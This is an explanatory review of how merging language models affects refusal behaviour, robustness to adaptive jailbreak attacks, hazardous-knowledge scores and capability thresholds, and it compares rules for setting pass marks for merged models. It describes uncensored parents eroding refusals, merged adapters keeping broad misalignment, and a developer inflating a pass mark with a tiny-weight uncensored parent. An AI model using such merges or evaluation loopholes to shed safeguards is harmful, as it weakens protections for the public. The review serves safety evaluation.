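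Using the same method to merge Qwen2.5's maths model with its chat model reduced both the maths model's mathematical ability and its safety, whereas the coding model from the same family became safer with little loss of coding skill. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, which could explain the loss of mathematical ability but not the loss of safety. A developer who had seen the medical, financial and coding results would have had good reason to expect the maths merge to work.

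These repairs all need a parent model that already refuses reliably. Hammoud and colleagues state the same condition for their safety-aware search, which discards a harmful question if no parent refuses it.

### Layers and directions

A model's layers process text one after another, and a merge can give a parent more influence in some layers than in others. Thakkar and colleagues compared three ways of sharing out the weights in SLERP merges of the medical specialist and the chat model:

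| Share given to the chat model | Unsafe responses | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in every layer | 20.6% | 62.1% |
| 70% in every layer | 11.5% | 61.7% |
| All of the first and last layers, none of the middle, graded in between | 7.7% | 62.2% |

The third merge gives the chat model only about half of the total weight, yet it is safer than the merge that gives it 70%. Ranking the two by the chat model's overall share would therefore get their order of safety wrong.

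*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version, layer by layer, to find the direction in which the weights moved when the model became safer. It then merges only the layers that fine-tuning moved in a sufficiently different direction, combining each with the matching layer of a model trained on safe responses. For a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, this cut harmful responses on one test from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original chat model's 11.3%, and the maths score rose slightly.

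They also tried selecting layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them, ignoring direction. Harmful responses fell only to 17.4%, and the maths score dropped from 78% to 42%, apparently because the layers that had moved furthest were the ones that had learned the maths. This is consistent with the Gemma-3 experiment, because the size of the changes helps decide which parent's changes prevail when they conflict, while direction is more informative about whether a change affects refusal at all.

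Merging selected layers also worked better than merging whole models in the style of Farn and colleagues. On the same maths task with Qwen2.5, the whole-model merge gave harmful responses to 17.7% of requests and scored 65.7% on maths, compared with 10.1% and 78.4% for *SafeMERGE*. But *SafeMERGE*'s merges included a model that the experimenters had trained specially for safety, and the whole-model merges did not, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the choice of layers.

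If safety lies along known directions, a developer might be able to spot a dangerous parent from its weights, without running it. *When Skills Meet Safety* tests this by estimating the safety directions from a public version of each base model with its refusals removed, then calculating how much of a parent's task vector lies along them. The share was about 0.1% for maths and coding specialists and 99% for the uncensored model. The second figure was so high largely because the uncensored model had lost its refusals in the same way as the model used to find the directions. Deleting the overlapping part of the task vector before merging reduced the Qwen merge's unsafe-response rate from 46% to 18%, about the same as the base model's.

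The benchmark also included a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Only 0.1% of its task vector lay along the safety directions, the same as for a harmless maths specialist, but merging it into Qwen raised the unsafe-response rate from 20% to 47%. Deleting the overlap made almost no difference. Checking for this overlap can identify one kind of dangerous parent model, but a clean result is very weak evidence that a parent is safe.

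AlignMerge is a more ambitious attempt to build safety into the merge itself. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, choose the merged weights by minimising a total cost with three parts:

cost = distance from the specialists + a × movement in safety-sensitive directions + b × (shortfall in alignment score)²

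The constants a and b set how much the second and third parts count. Sensitivity determines how heavily a change is penalized. In the paper's example, a change in a sensitive direction is penalized nine times as heavily as an equal change in an insensitive one. The shortfall is how far the merged model falls below a required alignment score, which the developer might set at, say, 90% of the base model's. It is zero if the merged model meets the requirement.

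That last part resembles a tolerance measured against the base model. But it is only a penalty, so the merge may fall slightly short if that brings it closer to the specialists. The alignment score also measures how well the model's internal activity separates safe from unsafe material, not its answers, so a merge could meet the requirement and still exceed a limit on unsafe responses. Roy and colleagues report that their merges of five model families were better aligned than merges made with TIES, MergeAlign and *SafeMERGE*, and at least as useful as the best specialist.

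### The base model and the merging method

Most of these experiments change several things at once, but the benchmark in *When Skills Meet Safety* varies them separately. It covers every combination of three base models, two skills (maths and the uncensored model), four merging methods and five merge weights. It tests each of the 120 merged models on 400 harmful requests, and counts a response as harmful only if two automatic judges both classify it that way.

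The choice of method mattered very little, with the four methods averaging within 3.5 points of each other across the other settings. In the Gemma-3 experiment, by contrast, some methods differed by 40 points with the same merge weights. The likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark adds only one task vector at a time to a base model. TIES and similar methods differ from plain addition mainly in how they handle conflicts between task vectors, which can't occur when there is only one.

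The effect of merging in a maths model depended on the base model. It lowered the unsafe-response rates of Qwen and Llama at every merge weight, from 20% to as little as 9% for Qwen. Most of this apparent gain came from judges mis-scoring requests for copyrighted text, but there was no sign that the merges made either model less safe. Mistral's rate was already 48%, and the same kind of merge raised it about as much as merging in the uncensored model did.

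### What a low unsafe-response rate can hide

A model can avoid giving harmful answers because its output is incoherent. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, found that task arithmetic, TIES and DARE could make merged models repeat themselves endlessly, in some cases in nearly all of their outputs, although the parent models hardly ever did so. A safety judge would presumably mark such output as safe. *When Skills Meet Safety* guards against this by reporting a maths score next to every safety score, so that readers can see whether a model seems safe only because it no longer works properly.

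Another problem is that most of the results above come from tests that put each request on a fixed list to the model once and count the harmful answers. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the request to the model and keeps trying. Farn and colleagues used only direct requests and left jailbreaks for later work. Their repaired models may have recovered all of their original safety, or only enough to refuse direct requests.

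*When Skills Meet Safety* ran both kinds of test on the same 50 requests. These are the unsafe-response rates for the three bases and for merges with 60% of the maths specialist's changes:

| Model | Fixed requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with maths | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with maths | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 50% |
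| Mistral-7B with maths | 64% | 54% |

The Qwen and Llama merges looked similar on fixed requests. When the testers put more effort into the attack, the Qwen merge's rate rose to 40%, while the Llama merge's stayed at 12%. A developer with a behaviour limit of 15% on fixed requests would have passed both merges.

A different attack on three further bases, each again merged with a maths specialist, gave an even sharper contrast. The Gemma-2-9B merge was the safest of all on fixed requests, at 2%, but rose to 60% under this attack, while the Phi-4-mini merge stayed at 14%. The first attack had produced the opposite ranking, with the Gemma merge near zero and the Phi-4 merge up at 32%. Results from a single adaptive attack can therefore be misleading, as results from a list of fixed requests can, though less often.

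With only 50 requests, the Qwen merge's 28% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 17% to 42%. The benchmark's creators had planned to report a general gap between fixed and adaptive results only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was 20 points for Qwen, 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral, so they made the weaker claim that fixed-request scores don't predict robustness, and said this departed from their plan. That claim seems well supported, since it needs only a few clear cases in which models with similar fixed-request scores differed greatly in robustness.

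In most of these cases the weakness came from the base model, so the results don't show that merging makes models fragile. Gemma-2-9B was already at 64% under attack before anyone merged it, and the Qwen merge resisted better than plain Qwen. The maths merges give little support to Song and Zheng's warning that merged models may be more susceptible to jailbreaks. Testing with fixed requests had failed to reveal the weakness in the base models as well as in the merges, so a behaviour limit that rests on such a test was already unreliable for the base model.

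Weaknesses inherited from the base model also limit what a repair can do. In the benchmark, deleting the safety-related part of the uncensored model's changes before merging lowered Qwen's rate under adaptive attack from 54% to 36% and Llama's from 34% to 16%, both below the unmerged base. For Mistral, the same repair returned the rate on fixed requests to the base's 48%, and the rate under adaptive attack fell only from 68% to 66%.

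## What merging does to capabilities, including hazardous ones

A merge can take a model over a capability threshold by doing what the developer intended. People merge models to make them more capable, and most would be pleased if a merged model knew more biology than either parent. If that knowledge includes how to grow dangerous pathogens, the same improvement could take the model past a threshold that both parents stayed under. Crossing a behaviour limit, by contrast, is also a failure for the developer, who wanted a better model and got one that refuses less often.

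A developer might treat the best parent's score as a ceiling and assume that if no parent is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, no merge of them will be either. This rule would be safe if merged models never scored higher than their best parent.

### Merged models and their best parent

*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* partly supports the rule. The paper tests merges of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with the coding version and with the maths version, using five methods. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, most merges scored between their parents, and on hard maths problems they did worse than both. But SLERP merges beat both parents on some subtasks. The evidence is also limited because it covers one model family and the scores appear only in charts, and one chart's caption says that all the merges did worse than their parents.

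Cohere got similar results with a much larger model. *Command A* reports that linear merging lowered scores by 1.8% on average compared with the specialist models. Coding was the least well preserved, while some scores improved. Large changes to the merge weights moved the scores in each domain by only 2–3%.

The largest of these experiments gives a different picture. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and merged random selections of two to 12 of them. The purposes of these models overlapped or even conflicted. One set included both a safety-trained model and one with its refusals removed. The table gives average accuracy over 16 standard tests, with the merges' scores calculated here from the published differences:

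| Base model | Base alone | Best of the 12 fine-tuned models | All 12 merged by task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 58.1% | 59.6% |

For three of the four base models, the merge beat all its parents. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong fine-tuned version. For the other three, all the smaller merges of six or more models and at least 80% of the merges of four also beat all their parents.

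The gains are small, at most 1.7 points. Even the best fine-tuned Qwen models scored below their base, so about half of the Qwen merges' lead over their parents only recovers what fine-tuning had lost. Models made with the other five merging methods mostly scored close to the base model or below it. Still, treating the best parent's score as a ceiling would have been wrong more often than right.

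An average over 16 tests can also hide a large change on one of them, which matters because a capability threshold usually covers one kind of ability. When Hitit and colleagues merged all 12 Llama 3.2 3B models with a method called Iso-C, average accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. But the score on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects, rose by 13%, even though nobody had chosen the method with PROST in mind.

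### Knowledge tests and skill tests

The merges of pretrained and instruction-tuned models by Hu and colleagues show which abilities are likely to rise above both parents. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Test | Pretrained | Even merge | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge, multiple choice) | 42.4% | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 16.3% | 43.0% | 55.8% |
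| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.4% | 47.5% | 77.1% |

The merge beats both parents on the knowledge test and falls between them on the other two, where one parent is far better than the other. Hu and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro gain over the instruction-tuned parent grew with Gemma model size, exceeding 4 points at 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The merges at these two sizes beat their better parent by at most 2.5 points. The biggest gain over both parents came from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Its parents scored 32.1% and 32.8%, and a merge with 90% instruction-tuned weight scored 37.8%.

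The instruction-tuned model probably already had much of this knowledge but used it badly on this kind of test, since mixing in 10% of a model that scored no better is unlikely to have taught it 5 points' worth of new facts. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models much too confident in their answers and that merging partly reversed this, but they offer no formal theory of why accuracy rises above both parents. If poor use of existing knowledge explains the gain, the parents' scores were too low as measures of what they knew, and a ceiling based on those scores was too low from the start.

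### Searching for the most capable merge

The merges described so far used standard recipes or a simple series of merge weights. In evolutionary merging, software tests a batch of merges with different settings, keeps the best settings, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process many times. The parent models need no further training. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used this method to combine a Japanese language model with maths models that worked mainly in English, producing a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese.

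A merge could plausibly cross a capability threshold by combining abilities that its parents hold separately. Solving maths problems in Japanese takes two abilities, and each parent of the merged model was strong in only one. A dangerous task might likewise need detailed knowledge of pathogens and skill at planning long laboratory procedures. Two parents with one ability each could both score low on a test of the whole task, while their merge scores much higher. Searching over many merges makes this more likely than trying a single merge, because the search discards candidates in which the abilities combine badly.

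Song and Zheng list evolutionary merging as a method that needs data to guide it, and the choice of data determines what the search improves. A developer who guides the search with ordinary biology questions may also increase the merged model's hazardous knowledge without measuring it.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes eight merged models produced by such a search. It gives examples of questions that at least one of the eight answered correctly and all the comparison models got wrong. The comparison models included a maths specialist, a coding specialist and a model with 72 billion parameters. These are selected examples, and eight models have eight chances to be right, although one comparison model also had eight attempts.

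### The hazardous-knowledge sweep

Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen scores came from a wider safety test. They varied the share of the instruction-tuned model from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and also ran every merge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen and more dangerous on WMDP. The table shows every second merge:

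| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 20% | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 60% | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 100% (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

They conclude from the WMDP results that merging doesn't release dangerous capabilities significantly beyond those of the pretrained model, which they call the "Safety Floor". They write that any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

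On WMDP, however, all nine Gemma merges scored above both parents, at 57.2 to 58.8. The Qwen merges with at least 40% instruction-tuned weight also scored above both of their parents, at 61.5 to 62.5. If a developer had set a limit of 57% on this test, both Gemma parents would have been under it, but every Gemma merge would have exceeded it.

The differences are small, at most 2.6 points above the pretrained Gemma model and 1.7 above the pretrained Qwen model, and the paper gives no margins of error. Nine merges in a row are also weaker evidence than nine independent results, because neighbouring merges are nearly the same model and all of them answered the same questions. But the rise has the same shape as the one on MMLU-Pro, so it is less likely to be noise. It would also be surprising if merging improved a model's use of expert knowledge in general but not its use of hazardous knowledge.

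The claim is slightly inaccurate even for the two pairs of models it is based on, and the word "inherently" extends it to every merge of a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, including merges nobody has tested. That can be true only if a merge is never more dangerous than the more dangerous of its parents. But Hu and colleagues' own main result is that merges can be more accurate than both parents, and the arithmetic of merging treats hazardous knowledge the same as any other knowledge.

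Even that assumption wouldn't be quite enough. The pretrained Gemma model scored slightly lower on WMDP than the instruction-tuned one, so a merge that scored between them would still be slightly above the supposed floor.

WMDP also leaves out the merges' much greater ability to follow instructions, which would make any hazardous knowledge easier to use.

A better reason to worry less about these particular merges is that both parents are public and merging takes little compute. Anyone who wants the merged model can already make it, so publishing it adds little risk, even if it is more capable than its parents. This argument holds regardless of the test scores, but not for a company that merges models it has never released.

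The claim also doesn't cover merges of two fine-tuned models, which are the usual kind. In Hu and colleagues' merges, one parent is the pretrained model, and the other parent's extra training was partly meant to make it safer. Suppose a pretrained model scores 40% on a test of hazardous biology, a version fine-tuned on virology papers scores 58%, and a version fine-tuned on laboratory manuals scores 50%. A merge scoring halfway between the fine-tuned models would score 54%, 14 points above the pretrained model. Both parents gained hazardous knowledge during fine-tuning, so the pretrained model's score sets no limit on the merge's. The developer could rely on the more dangerous parent's score instead, but would again have to assume that merges never score above their higher-scoring parent.

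### What the task retention rate measures

Researchers often summarise a merge in one number. Song and Zheng recommend the task retention rate, which *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merges of specialist models, calls normalized performance:

task retention rate = average over all tasks of (merged model's score ÷ specialist parent's score)

If the coding parent scores 60% on coding and the merge scores 57%, the merge retains 0.95 of the parent's score. If the biology parent scores 50% on biology and the merge scores 55%, the ratio is 1.10. The task retention rate is the average of the two ratios, 1.025, and a developer would probably call the merge a success.

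An average of this kind can hide a serious loss in one ability, so *ResMerge* (2026), which presents a merging method, also reports the lowest figure for any specialist. Checking a capability threshold requires the highest figure. In the example, both the average and the minimum hide a one-tenth improvement in biology, which would matter a great deal if the biology parent had been just below a threshold.

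The retention rate can also mislead when a model could score well by guessing. Suppose a parent gets 80% on a test with two options per question and the merge gets 65%. Guessing alone gives 50%, so the merge has kept half of the parent's ability, although the uncorrected rate is about four-fifths. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) correct for guessing in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, and found that omitting the correction inflated retention on one of their tests by about nine points.

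More basically, the rate covers only abilities that someone trained the parents to have. Developers rarely train a model to help with weapons, so the rate won't cover that ability. And if no parent has an ability, the formula divides by zero. Song and Zheng write that tests for skills present in a merged model but absent from all its parents "remain poorly developed". One approach they describe is to set tasks that need several of the parents' skills at once and see whether the merged model does better than any parent. That requires a tester to guess which combinations of skills might be dangerous.

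### Abilities that nobody trained for

Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging can create an ability that both parents largely lack. They merged adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to a fixed base model. Their adapters let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent had learned to classify this activity and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. The test was to discover a secret word that the model being read had been trained to conceal, a task neither parent had learned.

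Neither parent found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time. An adapter trained on both parents' tasks together found it 23.7% of the time, though, like the parents, it hadn't been trained to find secret words. The merges' success rates ranged from 6.2% to 12.6%, so the best merge beat both parents by at least 3 percentage points but succeeded only about half as often as the jointly trained adapter.

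Zhou and Rodolà explain the shortfall by comparing the weight changes. On the two base models they examined, the best possible mixture of the parents' changes reproduced only 37% and 30% of the change from joint training, measured by squared size. No choice of merge weights can supply the rest. As they gradually added the missing part back on one of these models, the success rate rose steadily to 23.7%, although the missing part was useless by itself.

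This is fairly reassuring about abilities that only appear when a model learns two things together. But it covers only one ability in one kind of adapter, and it doesn't rule out cases like Japanese maths, where the parents already have the necessary skills and the merged model only has to use them together.

When both parents have a trait they weren't directly trained to have, the merged model usually keeps it. Zhou and Rodolà merged an adapter trained to give bad medical advice with one trained to give risky financial advice. Both adapters had also become "broadly misaligned", meaning they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their merges kept 83–96% of this trait at every merge weight tested. An equal-weight merge of a misaligned adapter with a harmless one kept 1% or less.

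Between those extremes, the broad trait faded faster than the narrow one the adapter was trained for. In a merge with 40% of a harmless adapter, the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A tester who checked that merge with only general questions could easily have judged it safe.

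## Deriving a merged model's pass mark from its component models

A developer who has no limit designed for a merged model can calculate one from existing numbers, such as the base model's limit and the parents' scores. Several reasonable methods exist, but they compare the merge with different earlier models, and the same merge can pass under one method and fail under another.

In the invented example, the base model answers 3% of harmful requests harmfully and has a limit of 5%. Parent A answers 2% harmfully and parent B 12%. Suppose someone averages A and B with equal merge weights and tests the merged model on 500 harmful requests. It answers 30 of them harmfully, a rate of 6%. Another 500 requests might have given a slightly different rate, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, runs from about 4.2% to 8.4%.

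The table shows five rules applied to this merge, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points where a rule needs one. The merge passes if the whole interval lies below the pass mark and fails if all of it lies above. If the pass mark falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive.

| Rule | Pass mark | In the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Limit set for the reference model | 5% | Undecided |
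| Safest parent | Lowest parent rate + tolerance | 2% + 2 = 4% | Fail |
| Weighted average | Average of the parents' rates by merge weight + tolerance | 7% + 2 = 9% | Pass |
| Least safe parent | Highest parent rate + tolerance | 12% + 2 = 14% | Pass |
| Base fallback | The base model's own score, on every test | 3% | Fail, so the developer keeps the base |

Every row describes the same merged model, so the verdicts differ only because the rules do. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the 6% figure is also choosing the verdict.

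These verdicts treat the parents' rates as exact. If parent A's 2% also came from 500 requests, the true gap between A and the merge could be as small as 1.6 points, and the "fail" in the second row would become undecided.

None of the five seems to be a published safety standard for merged models. They were constructed for comparison, though most of them closely resemble something in published work, usually work on accuracy.

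### Keeping the reference model's limit

The simplest rule leaves the number alone:

pass mark = limit set for the reference model

A fixed limit protects the public from any merge that exceeds it, and a developer can't move it by choosing different parent models. The rule fails when the limit was based only on the reference model's own score. MLCommons faced a similar problem in designing an early version of its benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) warns that a figure such as 5% unsafe responses does not by itself show whether a system's risk is high or low.

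A developer who applies a base model's limit to a merged model can't also reuse the base model's test result. The rules for *AILuminate* require a developer who advertises a result to offer the same weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested, and to present anything else as untested. Averaging two models changes nearly all of their weights, so a merge of two systems with top grades would have no grade until it was tested.

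### Comparing with the safest parent

pass mark = lowest unsafe-response rate among the parents + tolerance

This rule preserves the best level of safety the developer already had. It suits a company that plans to replace parent A with the merge, because A's users would otherwise get a less safe product they hadn't asked for.

The greedy soup applies the same idea to accuracy, with a tolerance of zero. Wortsman and colleagues sort the candidate models by accuracy and start from the best one, so the soup can't score lower than that model on the held-out images. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) points out that this is true by definition, even if the procedure rejects every other candidate. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that merging helped, and it covers only the images used for selection. In the 2025 paper's experiments, greedy selection often did worse than combining all the models,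 because it rejected models that brought no immediate gain.

A harmless merge can fail this rule. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes merging several copies of a decision model that differed only in training randomness. On a multilingual test, the copies averaged 74.7%, the best copy scored 77.0%, and merges of two copies averaged 75.2%. With no tolerance, a typical merge would pass if compared with the average copy but fail if compared with the best. The paper concludes that merging these copies did no harm and brought no measurable gain, which seems right given how noisy the scores were. The best of several noisy scores also tends to be partly due to luck, so a pass mark based on it will usually be a little too strict.

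The safest parent may also be a bad model. A parent that refuses every request has an unsafe-response rate of 0% and would give a pass mark of 2%, which a useful merge might never reach. Different parents may also be safest on different tests. In the earlier merge of a model that graded medical requests with one that refused jailbreaks, each parent scored below 1% on the other's skill. The rule would require the merge to be nearly as good as the better parent at both skills, and none of the merges came close to that on grading.

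### Comparing with the weighted average

pass mark = (merge weight 1 × rate 1) + (merge weight 2 × rate 2) + … + tolerance

This rule protects against damage done by the merging itself. A score much worse than the average suggests that the parents' changes have interfered with each other.

Wortsman and colleagues use a version of this comparison for accuracy. They take the accuracy of an equal-weight merge of two models, subtract the two models' average accuracy, and call the result the interpolation advantage. This advantage tended to be larger when fine-tuning had changed the two models in less similar directions.

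A more common measure is the loss barrier, or error barrier when it uses errors instead of loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting point, showing them the data in different random orders. They then tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two and calculated:

barrier = highest error among the mixtures − average error of the two copies

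For all but the smallest network, copies that shared only their random starting weights had a very high barrier, and some mixtures did no better than guessing. The barrier vanished if copies of one network shared the first 3% of training, or if copies of a larger one shared the first 20%. Frankle and colleagues counted anything under 2% as no barrier, partly to allow for noise.

That 2% works as a tolerance only when the parents are of similar quality, a condition *BUMP* (2026) includes in its definition of the barrier. The range of mixtures includes both unmixed parents, so the highest error can't be lower than the worse parent's. For A and B, the highest rate is at least 12% and the average is 7%, so the barrier is at least 5 points even if merging does no harm. The weighted-average rule avoids this problem by testing only the merge the developer wants to use.

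A pass mark derived from the parent models can still pass a merge that nobody should release. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that a barrier of zero means only that the mixtures' loss never rises above the parents' average, and the parents may have been poor themselves. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) gives the same warning for parents that are both bad or that differ greatly. If two parents had unsafe-response rates of 30% and 40%, an equal merge of them could have a rate of 35% and pass a mark of 37%.

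The formula also needs a single share for each parent, which task arithmetic and layer-by-layer merges may not supply. The developer then has to decide what counts as a parent's overall share, and could choose a figure that gives a looser pass mark.

The weighted average is more useful for finding out what went wrong. In the example, the merge was at 6%, below the average of 7%, so nothing suggests that merging did damage. The merge is above 5% because half of it is parent B. Switching from averaging to TIES is unlikely to fix that, but giving B a smaller share might.

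### Comparing with the least safe parent

pass mark = highest unsafe-response rate among the parents + tolerance

This rule protects only against a merge that behaves worse than every model the developer started with. That happened with one of the TIES merges by Hammoud and colleagues, which was at 38.4% when its least safe parent was at 35.2%, so it would have failed even with a tolerance of 2 points.

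Song and Zheng use a comparison of this form to define two models as well connected if no mixture's loss exceeds the worse parent's loss by more than a small tolerance. They credit the definition to Frankle and colleagues, whose formula uses the average of the parents' losses instead. The two formulas give the same result when the parents are equally good, but for A and B, using the worse parent gives a pass mark of 14% and using the average gives 9%.

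The closest published use of the rule for safety is the "Safety Floor" of Hu and colleagues, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. All nine of their Qwen merges narrowly missed that floor on ToxiGen. Four would pass with a tolerance of 2 points, and all nine with a tolerance of 3.

The even merge of the two Gemma models illustrates how lenient the rule is. It passes by 0.1 points with no tolerance, although it scores more than 21 points below the parents' average and 43 points below the safer parent.

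The rule makes most sense when the people who will use the merge already use its least safe parent for the same purpose, because the merge then leaves them about as safe as before. It makes much less sense when that parent is an obscure model the developer downloaded because it was good at chemistry.

### Beating the base on every test

The last rule gives the developer a way out if the merge is disappointing. With scores arranged so that higher is better, it is:

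accept the merge if, on every test, merged model's score − base model's score > margin; otherwise use the base model

This protects each tested ability separately, so a large gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure of this kind, with a margin of zero, in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* Unusually, they made their specialists by randomly changing a chat model's weights thousands of times and keeping the versions that did well on a task. The tasks included mathematics, programming and putting a story's sentences in order.

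For each pair of tasks, the procedure tried up to 50 merges and scored them on 200 validation questions per task. It accepted a merge only if it beat the base on both tasks, and returned the base if none did. Ji and colleagues then tested the outcome on new questions. Across five base models, 21 pairs of tasks and five sets of random specialists, there were 525 evaluations:

| Outcome on new questions | Evaluations | Share |
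|---|---|---|
| Merge better than the base on both tasks | 279 | 53.1% |
| Merge better on one task and equal on the other | 88 | 16.8% |
| Merge worse on at least one task | 90 | 17.1% |
| No merge accepted, base returned | 68 | 13.0% |

All 457 accepted merges had beaten the base on both tasks during validation, yet about one in five did worse than the base on at least one of them afterwards. Choosing the best of up to 50 merges favours those that scored well in validation by luck. The check was still clearly worth having, because when the experimenters averaged the best specialist for each task and accepted every result, 57.9% of the merges were worse than the base on at least one task.

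The one-in-five figure may not apply to refusals, because the study had no safety tests and its random specialists may behave differently from fine-tuned models. The underlying problem probably does apply, since according to Djuhera and colleagues, widely used safety benchmarks have no separate validation questions, so researchers usually tune their merges on the same requests they use to report results.

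Testing the parent models does not replace testing the merged model. Suppose one specialist gains 1 point in programming but loses 2 in mathematics, and the other gains 1 in mathematics but loses 2 in programming. If merging averages these effects, the equal-weight merge is half a point worse than the base at both, although each specialist improved at its own task. Ji and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen however close the specialists are to the base, and even if their changes are at right angles to each other.

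A merge can also score higher overall and still make new mistakes. In a separate run, one of their merges solved 1,134 of 1,319 school maths problems, compared with 1,034 for the base. It corrected 159 of the base's errors but got 59 problems wrong that the base had solved. If all the problems had been harmful requests, the merge would have passed easily despite giving 59 unsafe answers where the base gave safe ones, and some of those might have been more dangerous than the ones it removed. The other rules have the same weakness. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, merges of two copies had almost the same accuracy as the copies but differed from each of them on about 5% of decisions.

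Results also depend on which tests are on the list. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports merges of several specialists, one of them trained to refuse. Greedy soups chosen for accuracy had refusal rates of at most 9%, 12.5% and 23% for models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to selecting for accuracy, which can exclude the safety specialist if it lowers accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging all the specialists reached no more than 25% even for the largest model, while task arithmetic reached 50%. But a developer who used the base-fallback rule with only accuracy tests would have no protection against a similar loss of refusals.

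Whether the even Gemma merge passes also depends on the choice of tests and base model. It scored higher than the pretrained model on all five of Hu and colleagues' tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 0.1 points higher on ToxiGen. A developer who used those six tests and treated the pretrained model as the base would accept the merge. Adding WMDP would reverse the decision, because the merge also scored higher on hazardous knowledge. Treating the instruction-tuned model as the base would also reverse it, because the merge scored only half as high as that model on ToxiGen.

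The rule becomes impractical when the base model is very safe or there are many tests. No merge can beat a base model that gives no unsafe answers. A merge that was only as safe as the base on ten independent tests would beat it on all ten by luck about once in a thousand attempts. A developer with many tests will therefore want to allow small losses on some of them, which turns the rule into a set of tolerances measured against the base.

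### How large the tolerance should be

The size of the tolerance matters nearly as much as the choice of parent. If the tolerance in the example were 8 points instead of 2, the safest-parent rule would give a pass mark of 10%, and the merge would pass.

Medical researchers face the same choice in non-inferiority trials, which check whether a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial that tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial allowed a difference of up to 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, and the researchers accepted the new treatment because the whole interval was below 8.

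AI researchers have borrowed this method. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It fixes a margin of 2 points for accuracy in advance, and recommends a smaller one for anyone for whom a wrong action would be seriously harmful. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing the margin on a practical need, such as an energy budget, instead of a round number.

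The same guide warns that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that two systems are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect one. This is why a measured rate of 6% is "undecided" when the pass mark is 5%. The data are compatible with an acceptable true rate of 4.5% but also with an unacceptable one of 8%. A developer who has to show that the merge is safe enough therefore can't count an undecided result as a pass.

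*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also uses a margin of 2 points, which its researchers think is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. They point out that the same margin means different things at different baselines. An increase of 2 points would double parent A's unsafe answers but raise parent B's by only a sixth.

A developer could use a ratio instead, but the choice of reference model would matter just as much. The merge has twice the base's unsafe-response rate, three times parent A's and half of parent B's. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark graded a model moderate-high risk if its rate was two to four times the reference rate, and moderate-low if it was half the reference rate or less. The merge would therefore be graded moderate-high against the base or parent A, but moderate-low against parent B.

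### Incentives

Basing the limit on the parents lets a developer influence it by choosing them, but some rules are much easier to exploit than others.

Suppose the developer in the example adds parent C, an uncensored model with an unsafe-response rate of 60%, at 1% of the merge weight, and splits the rest equally between A and B. C will probably have little effect on how the merge behaves, but the least-safe-parent rule now gives a pass mark of 62% instead of 14%. The rule doesn't take merge weights into account, so a very unsafe parent raises the pass mark by the same amount whatever its weight.

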